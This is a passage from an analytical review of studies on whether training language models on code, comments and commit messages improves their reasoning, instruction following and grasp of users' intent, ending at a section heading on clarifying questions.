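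In the closest thing to a direct test, Aryabumi and colleagues trained models almost entirely on code and varied its type. Replacing 15% of the code with GitHub discussions, Stack Exchange threads and notebooks improved reasoning by 6.3%. Replacing 20% with markup improved it by 2.8%. These results fit the explanation, but program files contain very little English, so almost any prose would probably help a model trained only on them answer questions in English.

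The largest gain in the same experiment, 9%, fits less well. It came from replacing 10% of the code with synthetic Python problems that software had formally verified. These may have included written descriptions, which would make them another sort of mixture. If they were mostly programs, code of high enough quality can improve reasoning without much explanation around it.

Zhao and colleagues did test a related idea, that models benefit from documents that reason step by step. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary text, then used it to pick out the mathematical documents that looked most like code. These were longer, heavily indented and divided into more steps. One example solves a divisibility problem under headings such as "Setup" and "Key modular reduction". When these documents replaced an equal amount of other mathematical text, the average mathematics score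 rose by 17.56%. The score on MATH rose by 23.17%, but the score on GSM8K fell by 6.29%, perhaps because simple problems don't need so much structure.

So step-by-step structure seems to help with difficult mathematics even when no program is involved. But these were mathematical documents, not mixtures of code and text, and they were more than five times as long as the problems in the comparison set. Fine-tuning models on altered code separates the effect of structure from that of explanation more directly.

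The data that code replaced, listed in the last column of the table, may explain as much as the definitions do. Arithmetic improved when Petty and colleagues replaced web text with code, but mathematics got worse when Zhao and colleagues replaced a mixture that included a good deal of mathematics. Both results make sense if code teaches a model more about numbers than an average web page does, but less than a page of mathematics. This explanation doesn't require comments or code-text mixtures to have any special effect.

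Goldberg's argument depends on comments, which Zhao and colleagues removed, so their results don't count against it. If code-text mixtures caused the earlier gains, that would fit his view that the pairing of language and code is what matters. Petty and colleagues, who left the comments in, also speculated that having a description next to the code might be important for the non-programming tasks that code improved. Neither group compared the same programs with and without their comments.

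### Code shares and kinds of task

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) studied how data mixtures affect different kinds of task, and whether the effects last. They trained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures, and tested them on commonsense, science, textual inference and the meaning of words and sentences. They then tuned every model on instructions and tested it again.

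The reported correlations between the share of code and performance on each kind of task are based on only three shares, 25, 35 and 45%. Every model was trained on some code, so the correlations can't show whether some code is better than none, and three points are too few to locate a best amount. The share of web text also varied, from 25 to 45 to 65% of the data, with code and curated sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers making up the rest. A task that seems to benefit from more code may therefore benefit from less web text instead. The curated sources also included GitHub and Stack Exchange, so some code and many mixtures of code and text weren't counted as code.

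Their other results give reason for caution about all the smaller experiments. Choosing web pages for their educational value, for example, raised the smaller model's score on textual inference by 5.0 points but lowered the larger model's by 4.4. If a roughly fourfold increase in model size can reverse the effect of a data choice, findings from models of 374 or 470 million parameters may not apply to the much larger models that people use.

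Differences between mixtures also didn't always persist after instruction tuning. For each test, Fan and colleagues correlated the nine mixtures' scores before tuning with their scores after it. The average correlation was about 0.5 for the smaller models and 0.6 for the larger ones, out of a maximum of 1. On two tests, the correlation for the smaller models was negative, so the mixtures that did better before tuning tended to do worse after it. People who use chatbots interact only with tuned models, but most of the experiments on code and reasoning tested models before tuning.

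## Is it the stated intent or the structure of code that helps?

If Goldberg is right, a model should learn less from programs whose comments have been deleted or attached to the wrong code. Both changes break the link between a description and its program, but deleting a comment also removes English from the training data. If deleting comments hurts a model and moving them doesn't, the comments helped the model as extra prose.

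### Deleting comments and adding new ones

Song and colleagues compared training on the same programs with and without their comments, which the experiments on reasoning had not done. They trained Meta's Llama 2 7B, already pretrained, on a further 40 billion tokens of Python. One version of the Python files had no comments, one had the original comments, and one had extra comments written by another language model. They tested the resulting models on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems with short descriptions. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of problems a model solves with a single program, and pass@10, the percentage for which at least one of ten programs works.

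| Further training | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@10 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.25 | 23.73 | 20.81 | 37.75 |
| Python without comments | 16.46 | 34.22 | 19.00 | 48.16 |
| Python with original comments | 17.07 | 39.06 | 20.40 | 50.90 |
| Python with added comments | 23.17 | 38.84 | 29.20 | 49.34 |

With one attempt per problem, the original comments made almost no difference. With them, the model solved one more problem out of 164 on HumanEval and seven more out of 500 on MBPP. One would expect a larger gain on HumanEval, because it favours a model trained on comments. The model has to write the body of each function from its first line and docstring.

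With ten attempts per problem, the model trained with the original comments scored 4.8 points higher on HumanEval and 2.7 points higher on MBPP than the model trained without them. Comments took up about a fifth of its training tokens, so it scored higher despite seeing less code. This modestly supports Goldberg.

The comparison probably understates how much descriptions help a model. Llama 2 had presumably seen commented code in pretraining, so even the model whose new data had no comments had already learned something from them. Song and colleagues also kept function and variable names, and a name like `largest_even` still describes the function after its docstring is removed.

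The added comments had a much larger effect when the model had one attempt at each problem, raising the score by a further 6.1 points on HumanEval and 8.8 on MBPP. But with ten attempts, the model trained on the added comments did slightly worse than the model trained on only the original ones. The extra comments seem to have made Llama 2 more likely to write a correct program on the first try, without widening the range of problems it could solve.

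Some of this improvement may have come from the models that wrote the comments. Song and colleagues had GPT-4 add comments to several thousand programs, then used 4,394 of the commented programs to train Code Llama, Meta's programming version of Llama 2, to write comments too. Code Llama could already solve 31.1% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. Its comments may therefore have passed on some of its skill, and some of GPT-4's, to a model that was much weaker at programming.

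Training on its own comments also improved Code Llama on some tests but not others. The gains can't be explained by a stronger programmer teaching a weaker one, although GPT-4's influence remains. On the same selection of files, Code Llama scored 33.5% on HumanEval with the original comments and 39.0% with the added ones, but its MBPP score fell from 44.8% to 43.0%. After instruction tuning, it was compared with a version that had trained on all the original Python files. The model with added comments scored slightly lower on HumanEval (65.9% to 66.5%) and higher on MBPP (58.6% to 55.8%).

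In a sample of GPT-4's work, these comments describe what the code does but not why anyone wanted it done. Above a line that finds every file ending in `.txt`, GPT-4 wrote "get all text files in the current directory". Above the lines that load Python's standard tools, it wrote "import necessary libraries". If such comments helped by pairing descriptions with programs, they provided intent only in the weakest sense, as a description of the code's function.

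### When a comment comes with the task

*On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, by Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi (2026), separates the effect of comments during training from their effect when the model is used. Two small programming models were each fine-tuned to repair faulty Java methods, once with comments and once without. Every version was then tested on 11,637 new methods, again with and without comments. The score is the percentage of repairs that exactly match the programmer's own fix, so a repair that works but is written differently counts as a failure.

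| Model | Comments in training | Score without comments at test time | Score with comments at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+, 220 million parameters | No | 3.26 | 3.73 |
| CodeT5+, 220 million parameters | Yes | 2.78 | 9.80 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion parameters | No | 5.57 | 7.90 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion parameters | Yes | 5.09 | 12.77 |

Training with comments helped only when the faulty method also had comments. On methods without comments, both models did about half a point worse than if they had never trained on comments. The models learned to use a description but did not get better at repairing Java code in general.

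Vitale and colleagues give the example of a method whose only line is `return sorted(list)`. Python sorts capital letters before lowercase ones, so the line is correct if the programmer wanted that order and a bug if she wanted to ignore capitals. Because the code is the same either way, a model can't tell whether to change it without a statement of what she wanted.

The size of the gain is less informative, because the comments may have contained part of the answer. Only about a fifth of the methods had comments from their programmers, and some of those were unhelpful. So Vitale and colleagues deleted them all and had GPT-3.5 write five sentences for each method, covering what it does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it and what properties it has. GPT-3.5 wrote these from the repaired method. When it wrote them from the faulty method instead, the gain disappeared, and CodeT5+ did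 slightly worse than with no comments.

The sentences about how the method works also seem to have contributed most. Without them in training or testing, CodeT5+ scored about 6.2, which is 91% above the baseline of 3.26. With all five kinds of sentence it scored 9.8, so more than half of the gain depended on descriptions of the implementation. Such descriptions are closer to a partial solution than to a statement of what someone wants. The rest of the gain came from the other four kinds, though, and a programmer who knows what a method should do could write those without having seen the repair.

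In translating a correct program, by contrast, a comment adds no information about what the program should do. In *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation*, Gupta, Meena and colleagues (2026) had language models add comments to 1,100 programs and translate them between five programming languages. Comments reduced the number of successful translations by 90% for one combination of models and languages, and increased it by 435% for another. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 successfully translated 129 of 250 Python programs into Java without comments, 224 with comments by GPT-4o-mini, and 113 with its own comments.

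Comments on a program's overall purpose improved code translation more than comments on each line did. For bug-fixing, implementation details mattered most. These results are compatible because line-by-line comments mostly repeat what a correct program already contains, but they can supply what a faulty program is missing.

Comments can help a model learn to translate code without telling it what anyone wants. TransCoder, a 2020 system, learned to translate between programming languages from separate collections of programs, with no translated examples. According to Gupta and colleagues, keeping comments in the training data of systems like this improved results for some pairs of languages because it made the languages easier to align. A Java programmer and a Python programmer may both write "sort the names" above very different code, and the shared English words can help the model match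 the two. A model could use the words this way without connecting "sort" to sorting. So even if deleting comments makes a model worse, that is not enough to show that it had learned intent from them.

### Damaging comments and damaging code

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) damaged both comments and code to compare how much each matters. They ran 3,331 fine-tuning experiments on models from five families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 120,000 training examples were spread evenly over ten programming languages, and each paired a written instruction with a program that GPT-4o-mini wrote in response.

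They then made 13 altered copies of this dataset, each with the same number of examples. The table shows the edits applied to an invented example, a function that returns the largest even number in a list. "Semantic" edits change words that carry meaning, and "structural" edits change the layout or form of the program.

| Edit | Effect on the program | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Delete comments | "Return the largest even number" disappears | Semantic |
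| Shuffle comments within a program | The comment moves to a different line | Semantic |
| Exchange comments between programs | The comment becomes "Connect to the printer" | Semantic |
| Write misleading comments | The comment becomes "Returns tomorrow's horoscope" | Semantic |
| Write better comments | The comment also covers an empty list | Semantic |
| Rename variables and functions | `numbers` becomes `var_1` | Semantic |
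| Replace keywords (two versions) | `return` becomes a nonsense word or an unrelated foreign word | Semantic |
| Remove spaces and line breaks | The program becomes one unbroken string | Structural |
| Use an invented programming language | Every keyword and name changes, but the layout stays | Structural |
| Write pseudocode | "FOR EACH number, IF it is even..." | Structural |
| Draw a flowchart | Labelled boxes and arrows replace the code | Structural |
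| List the steps in English | "1. Go through the list. 2. Ignore odd numbers..." | Structural |

Waheed and colleagues tested the resulting models on general knowledge and language, mathematics, and programming. Nearly all the edits lowered performance, and structural edits lowered it more than semantic ones, especially in mathematics and programming. The difference was clearer in larger models. Edits that made programs hard for people to read, including swapped and misleading comments, often did no more harm than milder edits such as deleting comments.

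Programs labelled as things like horoscopes remained useful training data. This seems to count against the idea that models learn from code because comments describe it, since such labels should make a program a poor source of grounding.

But the structural and semantic edits aren't designed to be equally damaging. Four of the five structural edits replace the program with something else, while most of the semantic edits leave its logic untouched. One semantic edit, writing better comments, isn't meant to do damage. The two groups' averages are therefore weak evidence of how much comments matter compared with structure of similar importance.

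The structural edits also had very different effects. On tasks other than writing code, pseudocode and flowcharts often did as well as real programs or better, though no computer could run them. The list of steps in English usually did worst, even though it described the same procedure in the same order. Models apparently benefited from compact, regular notation, even when it wasn't a programming language.

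Part of this result could support Goldberg's view. An instruction followed by a program or pseudocode pairs human language with a formal notation, while one followed by steps in English does not. The poor results for English steps would be expected if this pairing matters, but also if models simply learn more from concise notation.

Two other features of the experiment limit what it can show about comments. First, the models had all finished pretraining, which normally includes a great deal of commented code, so they may already have learned from comments how descriptions relate to programs. Second, fine-tuning on misleading comments could teach a model to ignore the comments in these examples without undoing that earlier learning.

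The more serious limitation is that every example kept its written instruction, so a statement of intent remained even when the comments were missing or absurd. In the earlier example, a docstring reduced the loss from 2 bits to 0.15. An instruction to return the largest even number can do the same, so deleting the comment would only remove a repetition and raise the loss by at most 0.15 bits. The programs also had few comments to begin with, because the prompt told GPT-4o-mini to give only the code and no explanation.

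A better test of Goldberg's claim within this design would be to swap the instructions between programs, so that a request for the largest even number came before a program that sorts names. This would break the pairing between each instruction and its code, but Waheed and colleagues didn't try it.

Their evidence that code helped at all was also weaker for language than for mathematics. For each of 14 models, they compared four versions: one with no fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on code, one on ordinary language, and one on an equal mixture of both. One of the two versions with code came first on 64% of the language tasks, compared with the roughly 50% expected if all four were equally good. On mathematics and code understanding, the figure was 86%. The experiment is therefore more informative about why code helps with formal tasks than about why it might help a model understand people.

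### Structure that no comment describes

Waheed and colleagues' results fit a rival explanation, that models learn reasoning from the structure of programs. Programs divide a task into steps, keep track of intermediate results and do different things in different cases. A model might learn to do these things without learning what any programmer wanted.

If the structure of code helps, the amount of structure in a program should matter. Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Code Is Equal*, measured structure mainly by cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds 1. They also counted the lines that do something, to separate complexity from length. They fine-tuned six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on programs at five levels of complexity, and on a mixture of all five. Every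 training set had 8,087 examples. They tested the models on mathematics, graduate-level science and other difficult questions.

Two sets of experiments allow a comparison that bears directly on intent. In the first, programs of different complexity solved the same problems, so the instruction stayed the same and only the program changed. In the second, the problems also differed, and harder problems needed more complex programs.

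Twist and colleagues report that training on one level of complexity gave better results than training on the mixture in 83% of their experiments (20 of 24). Chance alone would produce the same figure, so this is not strong evidence that structure helps. The comparison counts as a win for a single level if any of the five levels beats the mixture. If all six training sets were equally good, the mixture would come first one time in six, and at least one level would beat it the other five times, or 83% of the time.

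The shape of the results is more suggestive, because performance often peaked at a middle level of complexity and fell for very simple or very complex programs. Qwen models did best at a complexity of about 10 in both sets of experiments, although this was a low level in one set and the highest in the other. Mistral 7B, however, did worst in the middle. With five levels, six models and two measures of complexity, some regular-looking curves will appear by chance.

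The links between complexity and performance were also more consistent when the problems differed than when only the solutions did. If only the structure of the code mattered, varying the solutions to the same problem should have been enough. But when the problems differed, the instructions, difficulty and programs all changed together, so any of these could be responsible for the more consistent results.

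*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), traces a model's answers back to documents in its pretraining data. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much an answer's probability would change if a particular document counted for more or less in training. The method is approximate, but it allows a finished model to be studied without retraining it.

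Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each document in a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from one question to the next. For simple mathematical problems, a document that influenced one answer tended to have a similar influence on answers to other problems of the same type. The most influential documents usually didn't contain the answer, but many showed how to solve such problems with a formula or a piece of code.

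This supports the view that models learn procedures from code and can apply them to new numbers, but it doesn't settle whether descriptions helped. An influence score measures the effect of a whole document, and a page with Python code for calculating a slope probably also describes in words what the code does. The same document can teach a model the procedure and connect it with the words people use to ask for it.

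### Learning to reason from meaningless symbols

A cleaner test uses data that nobody wrote to describe anything. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) briefly trained small language models on sequences of arbitrary symbols before their ordinary pretraining. The sequences represent operations on a stack, a kind of memory in which the last item added is the first removed, and the model has to predict what the stack contains at the end. For example, after adding A, adding B, removing one item and adding C, the stack holds A and C. A simple program generates the operations at random, so the data contains no comments, requests or wishes to learn from.

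The warm-up used about 1% as many tokens as the ordinary pretraining on educational web pages that followed it. Shinnick and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to answer questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a certain film was born. On MuSiQue, a test of this kind, the warm-up raised the F1 score of a 135-million-parameter model by 3.9 points. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100. The gains on two similar tests were smaller, and a 360-million-parameter model showed almost no change on one of them.

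The warm-up made the models better at questions where each step depends on the previous one, but it didn't consistently help with questions that compare two separate facts, such as which of two films came out first. The models were no better at predicting ordinary text, and the larger one was slightly worse.

Not all orderly data helped. Shinnick and colleagues repeated the warm-up with a queue, in which the first item in is the first out. The operations looked identical, and only the rule for removing items changed, so the removal in the example above now takes away A and leaves B and C. Models that warmed up on queues did worse on the question-answering tests than models with no warm-up.

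They also checked whether the stack task had helped only by leaving the model's weights at a convenient size for further training. In an experiment with an even smaller model and an artificial test of following links in a chain, they shuffled the trained weights, which preserved their sizes but destroyed their arrangement. Most of the benefit for long chains disappeared. The model had evidently learned something specific about tracking the stack that it could reuse.

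A language model can get better at answering questions in English by training on data that contains no human intent. If code helps in the same way, better reasoning after code training doesn't show that the model has understood what programmers wanted. Programs do resemble a stack, since brackets close in the reverse order they open, and the function called last normally finishes first.

Shinnick and colleagues didn't compare their data with code, so the analogy is untested. Code also may not work the same way in ordinary pretraining. The stack task helped most when it came before any language, less in the middle of pretraining, and not at all on average when it came afterwards. Developers usually mix code with text throughout pretraining, or add more of it near the end, where Aryabumi and colleagues found a benefit. Models of 135 and 360 million parameters are also tiny, and larger ones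 might learn to follow a chain of facts from ordinary text without that help.

### What is left of the claim about intent

In these experiments, models improved on stacks of meaningless symbols and kept learning from programs whose comments were wrong. This rules out a simple argument for Goldberg's view, because we can't infer that statements of intent improved a model's reasoning just because they came with code that did. Zhao and colleagues' distinction between pure code and code-text mixtures doesn't justify that inference either, since a mixture adds worked steps and ordinary prose as well as descriptions of programs.

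The experiments with abstract data don't rule out that comments taught models to connect descriptions with programs. The structure of code can teach a model to follow a chain of facts, while a docstring can teach it what "largest even number" means. These are different abilities, and the experiments measured only the first. Comments did help in tests where a model had to act on a description, though the original comments helped Llama 2 only a little and the bug-fixing models needed comments in their input.

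Structure and intent are also hard to separate in the programs themselves. A check for an empty list adds a branch, which raises a function's cyclomatic complexity, but it may also be the only sign that the programmer wanted the function to handle empty lists. An experiment that removes such branches to simplify the structure also removes this evidence of intent. Even if the benefit came entirely from structure, models could still have learned something about what programmers want.

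A direct test would require training models from scratch. Developers could train three on the same programs and the same amount of English. The first would get each comment beside its own program, the second would get the comments attached to the wrong programs, and the third would get unrelated prose instead of comments. If matching comments to the right programs helps, the first model should do better than the second, which is trained on the same words. To test the claim about human intent, developers would also have to compare the models on requests unrelated to programming, in which a model must work out what a person wants.

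## Did code training make models better at following instructions?

Fu and colleagues attributed ChatGPT's reasoning partly to training on code, but they attributed its ability to follow instructions to instruction tuning. OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT supports this. It followed instructions well, even though OpenAI made it by tuning GPT-3, which had trained on much less code than the models behind ChatGPT.

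### What InstructGPT learned without much code

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning and ranked alternative answers for RLHF. OpenAI asked them to work out what the writer of each prompt wanted, to consider unstated wishes such as truthfulness, and to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear.

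The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's answers 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt began with text designed to make it follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

So a model can become much better at following instructions without a large increase in code. Code may still have helped, because GPT-3 had probably seen some, and Ouyang and colleagues didn't tune versions of GPT-3 that had seen more or less of it. The tuning took less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining, so it could hardly have taught GPT-3 what most English requests mean. More likely, GPT-3 learned this in pretraining, perhaps partly from commented code, and tuning got it to apply what it had learned.

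For example, Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 replied in fluent French with three more requests for stories, including one about a child with an imaginary friend, as if continuing a list of writing exercises.

InstructGPT could do this although more than 96% of its tuning data was in English. It also answered questions about code, which made up a tiny part of that data. When asked what a list named `C` was for in a short mathematical function, GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice answers without choosing one. InstructGPT explained the list in a paragraph, though not quite correctly. This evidence is weak, since Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts to illustrate the point and didn't measure how often each model succeeded, though they did note that GPT-3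 gave a real answer to the question about `C` about half the time.

Even if the effect is as strong as these examples suggest, it runs in the opposite direction from the one Goldberg needs, because InstructGPT learned from ordinary language to follow instructions and then followed them when working with code. It also followed instructions in French, so the transfer doesn't seem to depend on anything special about programs. According to Scale AI's (2022) write-up of a talk by Ouyang, none of the contractors were programmers, and he suspected that the transfer came from the variety of things OpenAI's customers used the models for.

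Another comparison supports his suspicion that variety matters. Ouyang and colleagues tuned two versions of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a public collection of language tasks with instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the version tuned on FLAN 78% of the time and to the version tuned on T0 79% of the time. Both collections were weighted toward tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as classification, while about 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas. Docstrings are even less varied, because they all describe programs.

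### Obeying, formatting and understanding

"Following instructions" covers at least three abilities. Suppose someone asks a model, "Write to my landlord about the broken boiler in under 100 words."

| Ability | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Obeying | The model adds more writing exercises to the list |
| Producing the right format | The letter is 300 words long |
| Knowing what the request means | The letter is short and polite, and thanks the landlord for the boiler |

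Code could help with all three. A docstring followed by a function resembles a request followed by a response, programs require exact formatting, and comments paired with code might teach models what words mean. Goldberg meant only the last of these by grounding.

Human preferences don't separate the three abilities, because a person who prefers one letter to another may be responding to any of them. The contractors who rated InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They were also judging responses to requests other people wrote, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a user may have wanted something different from what the contractor assumed.

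*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test that needs no human judges. It uses 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. According to *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), the test has 541 prompts, some of which require a response in a particular language or in JSON, a data format. Researchers usually count both the individual instructions a model follows and the prompts in which it follows every instruction. They can score strictly, or loosely by allowing minor changes to the response before checking it.

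IFEval mostly measures whether a model obeys instructions and formats its output as asked. A 90-word letter that mentions the boiler three times would pass a check for that length and number of mentions, whatever else it said.

*IFEvalCode* (2025) tests separately whether a program works and whether it follows the user's other instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, wrote working Python for 47.6% of the problems but followed the instructions for only 31.4%. In Shell, a language for giving commands to an operating system, 36% of its programs worked and 43% followed the instructions, so at least 7% followed the instructions but didn't work.

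Newer models do much better. According to *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed every instruction in 85.7% of IFEvalCode prompts. On CodeIF, a similar test, it followed 94.6% of individual instructions, but every instruction in only 66.7% of prompts.

Even if training on code improves a model's reasoning, we can't assume that it also improves instruction following, because a model can get better at other tasks without getting better at that one. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that selecting better tuning examples raised models' scores on tests of knowledge and answer quality but not on IFEval, a test of instruction following, where training on all the examples worked best.

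### Varying the code in pretraining

Researchers could measure code's effect directly by pretraining models on different shares of code, tuning them all on the same instructions, and testing them on requests unrelated to programming. A limited search of the literature found no study from 2025 or 2026 that did this, or that varied the share of comments instead. One may still exist, and developers may have made such comparisons without publishing them.

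The closest experiments each lack part of this design. Petty and colleagues carefully varied the share of code, but tested grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge rather than instruction following. Fan and colleagues tuned their models on instructions, but tested subjects such as common sense and science, and all their mixtures contained code.

IFEval alone wouldn't be enough for the missing experiment either. Code is full of brackets, indentation and fixed layouts, so training on it could make a model better at producing JSON, which IFEval tests, without teaching it anything about what people mean.

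### Commit messages as instructions

Researchers have tested code as instruction data during tuning, which takes much less compute than pretraining. *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treated each commit message as an instruction and the code change as the response. This is the closest practical use of Goldberg's pairing. Commit messages have an advantage over docstrings because many programmers write them as commands, such as "Add a check for empty lists".

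Such messages are a small minority, however. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 57.7 million commits that each changed a single file. They kept only those whose messages were more than four words long and began with a capitalized verb from a list including "add", "fix" and "remove". They also discarded commits whose code was very short or very long, or whose messages contained phrases like "work in progress". This left about 700,000 commits, or 1.2%.

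The filters also removed messages that referred to a numbered issue. These references are useless to a model that can't open the issue thread, but users explain what they want in those threads. The remaining messages were mostly brief descriptions of changes, averaging seven words. The data therefore resembled instructions more closely than the original commits did, but contained fewer links to the purpose behind the changes.

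Muennighoff and colleagues then tuned the programming model StarCoder on 5,000 of the commits and 8,587 examples from a public collection of chat conversations, only 2.5% of which contained code. They tested the result, OctoCoder, on 164 problems in three forms: repairing a function with a deliberate bug, writing a function from a description, and explaining a function in words. They scored each explanation by having the same model rebuild the function from that explanation alone. The table gives pass@1 in Python for different tuning data.

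| Tuning data | Repair | Explain | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 0.0 | 33.6 |
| Programming exercises generated by StarCoder | 23.6 | 0.6 | 43.0 |
| Conversations | 23.1 | 34.5 | 46.4 |
| Conversations and existing programming datasets | 28.4 | 28.4 | 45.0 |
| Conversations and commits | 30.4 | 35.1 | 46.2 |

Adding commits to the conversations made almost no difference to writing or explaining code. It raised the repair score by 7.3 points, probably because about a fifth of the commits were bug fixes and they showed the model how to make small changes. But adding the same number of examples from existing programming datasets instead raised the score by 5.3 points, so most of the gain didn't require commits. Most of StarCoder's improvement at following instructions about code came from the conversations, which contained hardly any code.

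Before tuning, StarCoder scored zero on explanations because it wrote code instead. It had seen many descriptions of programs in the billions of characters of comments it trained on, but it didn't provide one when asked. Tuning it on programming exercises hardly helped, because the answers were always code. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a benchmark for this kind of conflict between an instruction and a habit learned in training.

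Untuned StarCoder was also better at repairing code when the problems matched a format from its pretraining data, which included some commits laid out as old code, commit message, then new code. When Muennighoff and colleagues presented the repair problems in this layout, it solved an average of 30.5% across six programming languages. When they presented the same problems as ordinary instructions, it solved only 13.4%, while OctoCoder solved 27.0%. For repairs, then, tuning probably worked largely by making an existing ability available in a new format.

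This is some of the best evidence that pairing messages with changes in pretraining teaches a model to act on the messages. But in a smaller experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues pretrained a model of 1.1 billion parameters on commits, and it repaired only 3.2% of the Python functions, compared with 6.5% for a similar model trained on the same number of tokens of ordinary code. The model trained on commits did slightly better in JavaScript but worse in Java. It was trained on six languages rather than three, so the comparison isn't decisive.

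The position of an instruction matters in code completion too. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025) reports that instructions written as comments among the code can make a model's completions worse, and that putting the instruction in a separate field works better. One possible reason is that most comments in a model's training data are descriptions of code rather than requests for it.

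OctoPack tested models only on programming tasks and left the effect of commits on ordinary language tasks to later research. We therefore don't know whether tuning a model on commit messages would help it with a task like writing a letter.

### Code in general tuning data

Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models Reasoning*, varied the share of code in a more general set of instructions. They used ChatGPT to identify which conversations involved code in ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They then made three tuning sets, with no code, half code and all code, and tuned models from six families on each.

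Zhang and colleagues tested symbolic, logical and arithmetic reasoning, not instruction following, though this design could reveal a lot about it. Even a large improvement on those tests wouldn't show that code had made the models more likely to follow instructions or better at understanding them. Every example in the three sets was a request followed by a response, so all the models had the chance to learn to follow instructions. A model tuned only on code could do worse on everyday requests just because it had seen fewer of them.

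### Programs that check the answers

Code can also improve instruction following without being part of the training examples. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, describe AutoIF, a system developed at Alibaba in which programs check whether responses follow instructions. For "Keep your response under 20 characters in length", the program could be as simple as this:

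```
def follows(response):
    return len(response) < 20
```

Dong and colleagues wrote a small set of instructions by hand and had a language model create variations on them. For each instruction, the model also wrote several checking programs and test cases. Their method, AutoIF, ran the programs on the test cases and kept only the programs and cases that gave the expected result more than half the time. The model then translated each remaining program back into an instruction, and AutoIF discarded the original instruction if the two contradicted each other.

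AutoIF then attached the instructions to real users' questions, had the model produce several responses, and ran the checking programs on them. Responses that passed became training examples. Dong and colleagues also paired passing responses with failing ones and trained models to prefer the passing ones.

After this training, Meta's Llama 3 70B followed up to 90.4% of the individual instructions in IFEval, and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B up to 88.0%, both under loose scoring. Some of the improvement probably came from training on the kind of instruction that IFEval tests. But scores also rose by more than 5% on FollowBench, which has more varied constraints. Dong and colleagues argue that the training helps with instructions that a simple program can't check.

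AutoIF connects words to execution more directly than a commented file does, because it runs a program and uses the result to determine which responses the model learns from. During this training, the model needs to see only the request and the response, not the program. But AutoIF depends on a model that can already write a working program from an instruction and describe a program in words. Commented code gives models practice at both, so it may have improved instruction following indirectly, by enabling models to write the programs that check their answers. The same could be true of other training that rewards a model when its response passes an automatic check, a method that *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists among recent ways of improving precise instruction following.

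These programs can check whether a response follows an instruction, but not whether anyone would want the response. When AutoIF combined instructions with users' questions, some combinations made no sense, such as a request for help with a news article and a two-word limit. A two-word answer would pass the check but be useless to someone who needed an article. Dong and colleagues therefore had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how well each instruction, question and response fitted together, and discarded anything that scored below 8.

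## Do models infer intentions that the request leaves unstated?

Suppose a person asks a model to "remove duplicates" from a list of names, `["Bo", "ann", "Ann", "Bo"]`. Several programs fit those words:

| What the program does | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeps the first copy of each name, in the original order | `["Bo", "ann", "Ann"]` |
| Does the same but ignores capitals | `["Bo", "ann"]` |
| Keeps one copy of each name and sorts them, capitals first | `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]` |
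| Drops every name that occurs more than once | `["ann", "Ann"]` |

The right choice depends on what the names are for. Someone sending party invitations probably wants to ignore capitals and doesn't care about the order. If the names are usernames on a site where "ann" and "Ann" are different people, ignoring capitals deletes one of them. If the list is a queue, sorting it moves people ahead of their turn. None of these reasons appear in a docstring like "Remove duplicates", so a model trained on such files mostly learns which version programmers usually write.

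The usual interpretation of a request can be wrong. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a model that keeps one copy of each number, turning [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4], when the user wanted only the numbers that occur once, [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri writes that models settle such questions by matching patterns in their training data, "with no grounding in the user's specific intent". A programmer with no other information would also guess from experience, but can usually ask the user.

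### How often models ask

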